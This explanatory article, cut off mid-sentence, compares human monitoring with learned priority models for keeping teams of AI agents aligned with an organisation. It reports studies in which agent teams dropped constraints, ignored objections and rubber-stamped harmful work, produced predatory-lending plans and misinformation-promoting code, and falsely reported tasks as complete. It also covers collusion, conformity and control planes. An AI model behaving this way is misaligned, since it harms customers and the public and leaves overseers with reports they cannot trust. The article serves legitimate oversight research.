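# Keeping many AI agents aligned with one organisation's goals: human monitoring and learned priorities compared

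## What it means for an agent's goals and task order to serve an organisation

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that takes a goal, then plans and carries out its own steps towards it, such as reading files, writing code, sending messages or calling other software. Some organisations now run many agents side by side, each doing part of a larger job. Whoever is responsible for the result has to know whether each agent is working towards something the organisation wants and doing its tasks in the order the organisation would choose. People can check this by watching dashboards, reading plans and approving actions. Software can also check it, if it has first learned from people's feedback how the organisation ranks one piece of work against another. There is real disagreement about whether people or software should do most of the checking.

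### From broad aims to single tasks

An organisation's aims, such as keeping customers, staying secure and spending less, are broad and mostly too vague for a program to act on well. A coordinating layer has to turn each aim into jobs of a definite size, decide which agent gets each one, and check the results. This layer may be a person, ordinary software or another AI agent. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) calls the AI version a manager agent and gives it the duties of a human project manager. The manager agent breaks a goal into a graph of tasks showing which must wait for others, assigns the tasks to human and AI workers, follows their progress, revises the plan when circumstances change, and reports to the people in charge.

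Below the coordinating layer, subordinate agents receive tasks and choose their own steps, with widely varying degrees of freedom. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish an agent that carries out a narrow job to a strict specification from one with the authority to split its objective further and pursue the parts as it sees fit. The second kind may also hand parts of the work to other agents, so the chain of delegation can extend in ways nobody in the organisation planned. Tomašev and colleagues also stress that delegation involves more than dividing up work, because it passes authority and responsibility down the chain along with the task.

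Economists call this arrangement the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder or an employer, delegates work and some decisions to an agent whose interests or information differ from hers. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called the resulting losses agency costs. These include what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on assuring her of its good conduct, and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent still makes some decisions differently than she would have. Hidden action and hidden information both contribute to these costs, because the principal cannot see what the agent does once it has the job, what it knows, or what sort of agent she has hired.

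The textbook remedy is to pay for results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a goldmine whose owner cannot observe the miner's effort. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find gives him a reason to work hard even though she cannot watch him, and raises her expected profit to about $1,433.

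It is less clear whether this remedy is of any use for software agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay does not influence them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) keep the economists' vocabulary of delegation but replace the assumption that the agent has its own interests with misalignment and drift, meaning dispositions the agent has acquired that diverge from what the principal set. Rauba and colleagues are more willing to apply the whole theory. They cite experiments, many of them in simulated settings, in which language models pursued goals that nobody had given them, and conclude that designing rules and rewards is useful for AI agents too.

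A principal has to check an agent's goals and task order even when the agent has no hidden motive. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that an agent with the same incentives as its principal can still act against her wishes because it lacks information that she has. For example, an agent that hasn't been told about this morning's security breach will carry on with yesterday's priorities. Checking costs money, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats each permission an agent holds as a way to adjust agency cost. If the principal widens the range of actions an agent may take alone, she reviews less, but more can go wrong.

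### The right goal in the wrong order

A goal check tests whether what an agent is trying to achieve serves the organisation's aims. Agents usually fail it by pursuing a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent instructed to "resolve tickets quickly", which may close customers' tickets without resolving them, improving the measure without helping the customers. An agent can also fail the check while acting well at each step. Baum and colleagues borrow a case from the philosophy of self-driving cars, in which a car slows, merges and yields at all the right moments but still doesn't serve the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

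An ordering check tests whether an agent does its tasks in the order the organisation would want. An agent can pass the goal check on every task and still fail this one badly. Suppose an agent that maintains a firm's software fixes faults, patches libraries and tidies servers, but leaves the patch for an open security hole until Friday. A reviewer who looked at the tasks one by one would find nothing to object to, because each was worth doing and was done well.

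The two checks therefore need different evidence. A reviewer can often judge an agent's goal from its plan or output. To judge the order of its tasks, she needs to see the whole queue and know what has happened outside it, because outside events can make a correct order wrong even when the agent has done nothing differently. Tomašev and colleagues list several events that should trigger a reassessment by the coordinating layer, including a change in the specification, a cancelled task, an outage at an external service, and the arrival of a task with a higher priority than the current one.

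Dependencies between tasks determine some of the order. For example, a patch has to pass its tests before it goes live. The task graph settles these cases with little dispute. Choosing an order is harder when several tasks are ready to start and serve different objectives.

### A simple model of priorities

A small amount of arithmetic makes those cases precise. Give each task a score between 0 and 1 on each of the organisation's objectives, according to how much the task would contribute. Give each objective a priority weight, a number that says how much the objective counts when tasks compete. The value of a task is then the weighted sum of its scores:

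value = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

where w₁ is the weight of the first objective, s₁ is the task's score on it, and so on through all n objectives. The organisation wants the task with the highest value done first.

Suppose a software firm has three objectives (customer retention, security and cost) and three tasks waiting. Task A fixes a fault in the login page, which mostly helps retention. Task B patches a library with a known weakness. Task C removes idle servers that the firm is paying for. The firm normally gives retention a weight of 0.5, security 0.3 and cost 0.2. After a security breach, it changes these weights to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

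| Task | Retention score | Security score | Cost score | Value in ordinary times | Value after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix the login fault | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| B: patch the library | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| C: remove idle servers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

In ordinary times, the sum for task A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.46, and A goes first. After the breach, B has more than twice the value of A and must come first. The order changes only because the weights have changed, since the tasks and their scores are the same as before.

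Each of the three tasks beats the other two on one objective, so they can't be ranked without weighting the objectives. Tomašev and colleagues describe the coordinating layer's general problem as the same kind of trade-off, among cost, speed, quality, privacy and risk, where the best balance depends on the preferences of whoever is delegating.

The weights can be less exact than their decimals suggest and still put tasks A and B in the right order. The value of A minus the value of B is 0.7 × (retention weight − security weight), and the weight on cost drops out. A therefore belongs ahead of B whenever the firm cares more about retention than about security, and behind it when the firm cares more about security. A coordinating layer that used ordinary weights of 0.45 and 0.35 instead of 0.5 and 0.3 would still order the two tasks correctly, but one that kept using the ordinary weights after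 the breach would not. Rough weights are good enough unless the retention and security weights are nearly equal, in which case even a small error can reverse the order.

A weighted sum is risky for an organisation because a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any shortfall on the others. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the backups of customer data to save on storage, and the scoring scheme counts only benefits, so the proposal scores 0 on retention, 0 on security and 1 on cost. In ordinary times its value is 0.20, just below task C. In a cash crisis, with a weight of 0.8 on cost and 0.1 on each of the others, its value is 0.80 and it goes to the top of the list. A hard constraint can prevent this. It is a rule that no gain on any objective may override, such as a ban on deleting customer backups, and it excludes any task that breaks it before anyone computes the task's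 value. Masters and colleagues include both changeable preference weights and hard constraints in their formal model of the manager agent's work.

The model treats the scores as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them. It also assumes that the tasks take about the same time. If the login fault took ten minutes to fix and the patch took a week, a sensible engineer might well fix the fault first, despite the risk of a breach. Such refinements are easy to add, but the main difficulty is still knowing the weights and noticing when they change.

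### Measuring how wrong an order is

Suppose that the subordinate agent misses the change and keeps to the order A, B, C when the firm now wants B, A, C. How bad is that? One common measure is Kendall's rank correlation, a statistic named after Maurice Kendall. It compares two rankings pair by pair. Three tasks make three pairs. The agent has A before C, which is right, and B before C, which is right, and A before B, which is wrong. The statistic is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs:

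(2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3

Two identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and two unrelated rankings have an expected value of 0.

The statistic has a weakness as an ordering check because it counts every wrong pair equally. After the breach, an agent that worked in the order B, C, A would also score 1/3, but its mistake would be much smaller than that of the agent that kept the old order. It would have swapped two tasks whose values differ by 0.14. The agent that kept the old order swapped two whose values differ by 0.35, and left the firm open to a second attack while it fixed the login page.

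Long queues make this worse. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, leaves the only urgent one until last and puts the other nine in perfect order. Nine of the 45 pairs are wrong, and the correlation is 0.6. With a hundred tasks and the same mistake, the correlation is 0.96, which would probably please a manager who saw it on a dashboard. The statistic is a fair summary of how well the agent's ranking matches the organisation's over the whole list, but a poor way to detect a misplaced urgent task. Anyone who uses it should separately check what the agent has put first.

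### In the loop and on the loop

When people check an agent's actions, it matters a great deal whether the agent has to wait for them. The usual terms for this distinction, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", have been used loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. An agent that acts only if a person approves has a gate, even if the approval has become routine, while an agent that gives a person a short time to object and then goes ahead has a switch.

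Baum and Laux describe one person on the loop who watches a dashboard and can step in at once, and another who reads the logs daily or weekly and can only affect what the system does next. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant in the second way, reading its anonymised conversations with students after the event and giving feedback on at least five a week. Baum and Laux also count someone as on the loop if they set limits on what the system may do before it starts and revise those limits based on what it then does.

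The same employee can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. In the software firm, the lead engineer might have to approve every release to the live systems, which puts her in the loop for releases. The agent picks its own next task, but she can see and rearrange the queue, which puts her on the loop for the order of work.

An approval request normally concerns one action. When the agent asks to release the login fix, the engineer sees a sound fix to a real fault and approves it, but the request may not show that the patch is still waiting. Approval requests therefore work well for checking an agent's goals, but they do little to check the order of its tasks unless they also show what the agent has put off.

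Gates also take up people's time. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each reply before it goes out, she is making every decision herself again, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. Largely for this reason, Masters and colleagues want people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they keep control of the objectives while the manager agent runs the work from moment to moment. Neither position guarantees that anyone is paying attention. Faas and colleagues remark that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight, and neither does a dashboard that nobody reads.

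### The two positions

The first position is that people should do the checking. Human monitoring here means supervision through dashboards, plan reviews, approvals, alerts and audits, whether people are in the loop or on the loop. Its supporters argue that the organisation's priorities are in the heads of the people who run it, and that these people learn of a breach, a lawsuit or a lost customer from sources the agents may not have. They can then say what the news means for current work before anyone has written it down. This argument does not require people to be quick or tireless. In the running example, the lead engineer hears of the breach, opens the queue and moves task B to the top, though she may never have thought of her priorities as numbers.

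Human monitoring means supervision through dashboards, plan reviews, approvals, alerts and audits, by people in the loop or on it. Supporters argue that the people who run an organisation know its priorities best, even if they are neither quick nor tireless. They hear of a breach, a lawsuit or a lost customer from sources that agents may not have, and can say what the news means for the current work before anybody has written it down. In the running example, the lead engineer hears of the breach, opens the queue and moves task B to the top, though she may never have thought of her priorities as numbers.

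The alternative to human monitoring is to have software do the checking. A learned priority mapping is a model, fitted to feedback, that predicts how the organisation would rank tasks or actions. The software scores every agent's choices against those predictions and can pass doubtful cases to a person, which is called escalation. "Learned priority mapping" is a descriptive label for a family of methods, not an established term. LaCroix mentions one of these methods, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts out uncertain of a person's objective and learns about it from what she does. Baum and colleagues propose a similar approach, except that people write the rules, values and conditions for escalation themselves and revise them after inspecting the results. The advantage of a learned mapping is that software can compare each choice with the whole queue, for every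 agent, all day. The danger is that the feedback may be out of date. In the earlier example, if the feedback doesn't yet reflect the breach, the software will still rank the tasks A, B, C and give a perfect score of 1 to the agent that keeps to the old order.

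## How an organisation's aims get lost when work is divided among agents

Dividing work among agents causes some of the errors that checkers, whether people or software, must catch. Every agent in a team can do its own task competently while the team produces something that the organisation would have rejected from a single employee. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and their collaborators. It compared the results of single agents and teams of agents running the same model on the same jobs.

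### Twelve jobs, done alone and in teams

In ten of the twelve jobs, a simulated consultancy had to write a proposal to solve a client's business problem. Shen and colleagues based each problem on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so the most profitable answer was usually close to what had got a real company into trouble. In one job, a bank wants 25 per cent more profit from consumer lending within 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. Countrywide Financial paid a $335 million settlement over similar discriminatory lending.

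The consultancy's agents have job titles, such as research director or web-search intern, and work by emailing one another. The communication director writes the proposal. The single agent gets the same client request, a list of the roles, and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them before writing. This makes it less likely that the job titles alone explain any difference between the two.

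Seven language models from different providers then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and, separately, on how well it followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Shen and colleagues call the second number an ethics score but claim only that it measures adherence to the developer's specification.

The other two jobs went to a software team in which a project manager agent splits the work into tickets and coding agents carry them out. Each coding agent needs another's approval for its work, and the coding agents have no other way to communicate. One job is to build a news recommender that picks 50 articles with as many views as possible and very little misinformation, using data in which false articles tend to attract more views. The other is to write a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening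 reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues scored both jobs by running the finished code on new data, so these results don't depend on a model's judgement.

### The size of the gap

With Opus 4.1, a Claude model released in August 2025, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on adherence. In the consultancy, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher on adherence, on a scale of 1 to 7.

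Some of that lead came from single agents refusing jobs more often than teams did, since refusals received near-perfect adherence scores. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, single agents still led by 2.27 points, so refusals account for a little over a fifth of the gap. On a job about expanding a social media business, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41. On one about selling painkillers, the averages were 5.16 and 3.42.

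Model judges might simply reward cautious wording. To test this, Shen and colleagues paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, and told them to judge what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, regardless of how politely it was phrased. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The model judges had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Both groups scored teams lower, but the gap was smaller among the human raters, so the model judges may have exaggerated it somewhat. The human raters were members of the public with no training in ethics or law, and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed.

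### A constraint that nobody passed on

Shen and colleagues searched the transcripts for causes and found that constraints tended to disappear when the work was split up. A single agent reads the whole request, so it sees any constraints when it decides what to do. In a team, the coordinating layer reads the whole request and then writes shorter ones for the subordinate agents. If a shorter request omits a constraint, and the agent receiving it neither infers the constraint from its training nor asks about it, the agent completes its piece without the constraint and other agents build on the result. In the consultancy, agents with a view of the whole problem sometimes raised concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches completed their tasks without raising any.

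One run of the news job shows how badly this can go. The task description told the agents to keep misinformation below 5 per cent of the recommended articles. The single agent ranked articles with this formula:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

An article that was certainly false would keep only 30 per cent of its engagement score. The agent still missed the limit, since 10 of its top 50 articles were misinformation, but its code at least pushed in the right direction. The team's code used a different formula:

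score = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

It then ranked the highest scores first, which promoted the articles the system had identified as false. Of the team's top 50, 44 were misinformation. They drew 4.1 million views, against 2.7 million for the single agent's list. Another agent on the team had written documentation that listed "minimize spread of misinformation" as a goal, but it gave the limit as 20 per cent instead of 5.

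The team's formula contains no term for views. It would be a reasonable way to list suspect articles for moderators to inspect, and an agent whose ticket mentioned only detecting misinformation could easily have written it for that purpose. If so, the agent misunderstood what the list was for, rather than sacrificing accuracy for popularity. The list would be equally bad in either case, but the remedies differ, because training a model to care more about misinformation won't help an agent that is wrong about which end of the list readers will see.

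Checking the pieces separately would probably not have caught the error, because the documented goal was sensible and the code ran. A person or program had to compare the finished list with the original request.

### Objections that changed nothing

In the consultancy, some agents noticed the problem and emailed the others about it, but those that had not considered ethics often ignored the emails. When an agent refused to take part, the rest stopped writing to it and kept exchanging drafts among themselves. The communication director therefore received most of its material from agents that had gone along with the request, and was less likely to write a proposal that turned the client down.

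Objections that did get through often became caveats. In one run of the bank job, the team proposed to find customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and to make automatic refinancing offers to those about to pay off their loans. Some agents had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a section on documenting the business reasons for these plans in case a regulator asked. The proposal scored 5.5 out of 7 on business value and 2.5 on adherence. An agent working alone refused to target these customers and suggested a programme to improve their finances, which scored 2 on business value and 7 on adherence. Shen and colleagues put the team's behaviour down partly to helpfulness, since developers train models to accommodate requests and in a team the requests come from other agents.

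Peer approval in the software team did not work much better. In another run of the news job, an agent writing an evaluation script received no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximised it. It asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve the script. That agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Approving agents generally ran the existing tests and passed the ticket. Shen and colleagues also list among their contributions mitigation experiments in which simple review-based remedies failed to close the gap. They give no details, so the evidence against peer review comes mainly from the software team's approvals.

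Agents may still be able to review one another. *Artificial organisations* argues that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable members by separating their roles and having some review the others' work adversarially, and that teams of agents should do the same. In its example, one agent drafts a document and another, the Corroborator, checks that its facts are supported. Shen and colleagues blame the separation of roles for lost constraints, while *Artificial organisations* treats it as a safeguard. The two views are compatible if the quality of review depends on whether the reviewer has other work. The Corroborator only looks for faults, whereas each agent in the software team reviewed others' tickets alongside its own. Shen and colleagues leave dedicated monitor agents to future work.

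Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, hubs, flat groups and random networks. The structure had only small effects on either score. The agents' instructions mattered more. Adding even a few agents prompted to ignore ethics lowered adherence without a proportionate gain in business value.

### Other models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The table gives the change in adherence, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a team does the job instead of a single agent.

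| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis policy | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | no significant change from Opus 4.1 |

The gap almost closed in two settings, but not in the news job. There, single agents and teams both kept to the specification better with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, but they improved by about the same amount, so the teams stayed behind. In the consultancy, Opus 4.5 teams still produced a few proposals with very low adherence, which the average obscures. These came from a job about building a car plant in Detroit and another about influencing voters. Shen and colleagues hypothesise that Anthropic gave the newer model extra safety training for work as an agent.

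Sonnet 4, another Claude model, had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models did not follow the pattern. GPT-4.1 scored low on adherence whether it worked alone or in a team, perhaps because OpenAI had not trained it on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-5-mini was less effective in teams because its agents often failed to send their emails or format them correctly.

Dividing work among agents does not always make them more effective. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News in *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that in many settings current agents "do not actually work very well as a team". An informal comparison of later Claude models, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, found that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated poorly and left conflicting code changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos mostly avoided such conflicts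 by working on their own files, but this leaves open whether the combined files did what was wanted.

Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, a model follows its specification when working alone but not when working in a team. Their evidence supports this well. An organisation can't use it to estimate how often the problem will occur in ordinary work, because they designed all twelve jobs so that a business goal conflicted with the specification.

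### From a developer's rules to an employer's priorities

A bank that wanted only profit would have preferred the teams' proposals, so on a literal reading the teams served their employer better than the single agents did. This makes it harder to use the study as evidence about organisations in general, because in the consultancy the business goal came from the client and the rules came from Anthropic.

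The news job applies more directly to organisations. The employer's task description included both the 5 per cent limit and the target for views. The teams recommended more misinformation than the single agents did, so they lost one of the employer's priorities while pursuing another. This was also the job in which the newer model failed to close the gap, so it probably deserves more weight for an organisation than the ten consultancy jobs.

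The study's results also suggest that an employer's priorities would be more easily lost than a developer's rules, although it did not test this. Anthropic's training applies to every copy of the model, yet the rules still lost much of their influence once the agents had narrow tasks. An agent normally learns an organisation's priorities only from the instructions it receives. If the instructions omit them, it has little else to infer them from.

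Shen and colleagues did not examine the order in which agents did their tasks, but the same omission would undermine a check of that order. At the software firm in the earlier example, just after the security breach, the manager agent might give the library patch to a subordinate agent that already has ten tickets. If the new ticket describes the patch but doesn't mention the breach, the subordinate may well put it eleventh and complete it correctly but a week late.

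### Failures in ordinary teamwork

Teams also fail when no rule conflicts with the goal. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard classification of these failures. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the task. For the first version, expert annotators studied five open-source frameworks for building agent teams on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). A language model labelled the later dataset of 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which also matches each group of failures to a place where a check could go. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same classification and gives the percentages below for some of the 14 kinds.

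| Group | Examples | Where a check could go |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%) | The task and role given to each agent |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3% in all) | Drifting from the assigned task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) | The handoff from one agent to the next |
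| Task verification | Approving faulty output (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) | The test for whether the joint work is finished |

By these figures, agents seldom ignored one another, although this was one of the main problems in the consultancy. They were several times more likely to proceed with an ambiguous request without asking what it meant. However, the percentages don't reflect how serious each failure was, and ignoring a warning about predatory lending could harm a firm much more than failing to ask for clarification many times.

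Labels for the causes of failures are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that language models acting as judges disagreed about these causes even when given the same material and definitions. It also found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal, so a dashboard that only showed whether each job had finished would count many of them as successes.

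Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would be enough. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they argued that a badly structured organisation can fail catastrophically even if its members are sophisticated. They also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but these helped too little. The Opus 4.5 results are some evidence against their view, because changing the model nearly removed the gap in two settings where structural changes had done little for the older model. But those results concern adherence to a specification, and most of the failures in the table are simpler mistakes.

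Two taxonomies from October 2026 extend this work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers agents that serve different principals and keep private information from one another. Some of the earlier failures, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history, don't arise there, but others appear that can occur only when agents have separate principals. An organisation that runs all its own agents is closer to what Cemri and colleagues studied. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* follows errors through several rounds of discussion between agents. It includes only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same errors do no harm.

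### Slightly wrong requests

An agent can faithfully carry out a clear request and still do damage if the request was already slightly wrong when it arrived. Tomašev and colleagues explain this using an idea from the study of human organisations, the "zone of indifference". This is the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority will carry out without thinking critically about them. For a current AI system, safety training and system instructions set the edges of the zone, and the system complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule.

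Suppose the head of the software firm wants to stop paying for idle servers. The manager agent turns this into a request to cut spending on servers and storage by a fifth. An infrastructure agent then asks a third agent to remove the largest storage volumes that nobody has opened in six months. The third agent finds that these are backups of customer data, which nobody opens unless something has gone wrong, and deletes them. Each request is a fair reading of the one before it. The firm has a hard constraint against deleting customer backups, but the original request didn't mention it, and no agent saw a reason to pass it on.

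A constraint is more likely to be lost when work passes through more agents. If each handoff has a 95 per cent chance of preserving a constraint, and no later agent restores a lost one, the constraint has about a 77 per cent chance of surviving five handoffs (0.95⁵) and about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten.

Tomašev and colleagues present the zone of indifference as a risk for future networks of agents, but they did not test it experimentally. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, provides some evidence that agents do behave this way. It describes a study by Barrak of a chain of three agents: a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents, including the critic, corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

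Differences in rank may make agents even less willing to object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large difference in experience or status can stop a junior crew member from speaking up. A subordinate agent may be similarly reluctant to challenge its instructions, because training has made it agreeable and inclined to obey. The difference can also lead the agent giving the instructions to leave out information that it wrongly assumes the subordinate has.

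As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent should recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous in its context, and then question the sender or ask a person to verify it. In the example, the third agent would stop when it saw what was on the volumes. The right amount of friction is hard to set. An agent that queries everything would soon tire the people who have to answer, but one that queries only obvious violations would still carry out ambiguous requests without checking.

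Reid and colleagues favour the simpler approach of replacing free-form messages between agents with forms that have fixed fields. In their example, an office chatbot asks a booking agent to arrange a contractor's trip to Sydney. With a plain-text request, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request is a form, the agent finds the departure airport field empty and stops to ask. A field for hard constraints could have saved the firm's backups in the same way, if the form's designer had thought to include one and the manager agent had filled it in.

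### Agents that go wrong together

Each failure described so far started with one agent and spread because the others let it through. Agents can also depart from their task as a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a 2025 warning by Hammond and others that agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single agent has, and argues that recent incidents have confirmed it. It concludes that a group doesn't necessarily share the safety properties of its members, even ones as basic as being open to monitoring and correction.

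A group can also go wrong without colluding, because its members tend to agree. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated how opinions spread among agents, using nine language models and a hundred pairs of opposing positions. Each agent was drawn to both the majority view and its own built-in preference, and conformity could lock a population of individually well-behaved agents into a misaligned position. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case study of a team estimating probabilities, in which criticism from peers pushed out a correct minority view.

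Agreement among agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Copies of one model, with the same training and similar instructions, have even more in common, so a coordinating layer's vote among five copies may be little more reliable than one copy's answer.

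## The case for human monitoring through dashboards and approvals

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an organisation that wants an independent check on its agents has good reason to ask a person. Supporters of human monitoring think of it as a process that starts before an agent runs and continues after it has finished, which is more than the click on "approve" that people usually picture.

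### From registration to audit

Someone first registers each agent, recording who owns it and what it is for. Many firms seem to have skipped this step. Charlotte Dunlap, a research director at the analytics company GlobalData, says in the business technology outlet Verdict that most organisations lack a clear view of which agents they have, what the agents are for and what they may do. She gives no figures but describes firms with hundreds or thousands of agents, built by different teams on different platforms.

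Each task then gets a link to the objective it serves. At the software firm, the ticket for the library patch would link to the security objective and list any hard constraints that apply. The agent that receives the ticket can see what the result is for, and a person reading the task list can spot a task that serves no objective.

Before work starts, the agent submits a plan and a reviewer reads it. Mistakes are easiest to correct at this point. A reviewer who saw a plan to delete the largest storage volumes that nobody had opened in six months could have asked what was on them while the backups still existed.

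During the work, the agent stops for approval before certain actions, usually ones that are expensive or hard to undo. Amazon Web Services offers two tiers of human validation in Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. With user confirmation, the person accepts or rejects the action that the agent proposes. With return of control, the person can also change the action's details or add context before it runs. Suppose the agent proposes to release the login fix an hour after the breach. User confirmation lets the lead engineer refuse, while return of control also lets her mention the breach. OpenAI designed Operator, its browser agent, to require a person to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email.

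Alerts cover actions that nobody approves one by one, such as a burst of errors or an attempt to open a forbidden file. A person who receives an alert can pause or redirect the agent without discarding its work so far. Afterwards, someone audits the record against the goal and priorities the agent was supposed to follow, and clarifies whatever was unclear.

### Sheridan's supervisor

The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed a general account of this role, called supervisory control, from work at MIT in the 1970s on remotely operated undersea machines. As Baum and colleagues summarise it, the supervisor of an automated system plans the task, teaches the machine the plan, monitors its work, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. Registration, tickets and plan reviews are part of planning and teaching, dashboards and alerts are part of monitoring, and audits are part of learning.

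Monitoring is the weak part of human supervision. The more of the work a machine does, the less its supervisor can monitor without taking the work back. People are also bad at watching for long periods, because their attention drifts and odd readings come to look normal. Baum and colleagues conclude that effective supervision has to shift towards planning and teaching before the run and learning after it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks human monitoring mainly means watching screens, but it fits an older idea of good management. Peter Drucker, the management theorist, advised managers to set goals and limits beforehand, leave the subordinate to do the job, and assess the results.

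Drucker could assume that a subordinate was a competent human. An employee picks up the firm's priorities from her colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she sees why something matters and correct her if she doesn't. Baum and colleagues argue that neither works reliably with an AI agent, so the manager has to write down reasons that an employee would have absorbed. Sheridan's account also needs some adjustment, because he built it for physical systems, where there is a clear fact to check, such as whether an undersea vehicle is at the right depth. Whether the patch should come before the login fix depends instead on what the firm wants.

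### What control planes show

Vendors sell software for much of this process under the name "agent control plane", a layer above the agents that deploys, monitors and governs them. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* lists eight capabilities. The control plane keeps a catalogue of agents and tools, checks identities and permissions, and enforces policies about which tools and data an agent may use and which actions it may take. It directs each request to a suitable agent, runs the agent's actions and handles errors, and manages what agents remember between tasks. It also tracks versions and collects logs, metrics and traces.

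Vendors disagree about how many agents one control plane should cover. According to Verdict, ServiceNow says its product governs every agent in a company regardless of who built it, and IBM and Salesforce also favour a separate layer above the agents. Microsoft and Oracle keep this kind of management inside their own platforms and product families. If the agent that patches libraries and the agent that fixes logins run on different platforms, a dashboard that covers only one platform can't show the whole queue to someone checking the order of tasks.

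Even a dashboard that covers all eight of IBM's capabilities doesn't record why an agent chose one task ahead of another. It might show the lead engineer that the maintenance agent has finished fourteen tasks today, failed at one, spent $60 and touched only the systems it has permission to touch. All of this could be true even if the agent is leaving the security patch until Friday. Policy enforcement comes closest to filling this gap, but the firm's policies permit both the login fix and the patch. Request routing determines which agent gets a job, but not whether that agent should drop what it is doing.

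The goal check works somewhat better, because a reviewer can compare the logs with the agent's registered purpose. But she should be careful with the agent's reports about itself. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which Shapira and others attacked live agents to find their weaknesses. Some of the agents reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed that it wasn't.

### A view that would show the order

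For the ordering check, the lead engineer needs to see each choice next to the alternatives and the priorities behind it. Suppose she learns of the breach by phone at 9:40 and opens a view that shows this at 10:40. The entry for the maintenance agent might look like this.

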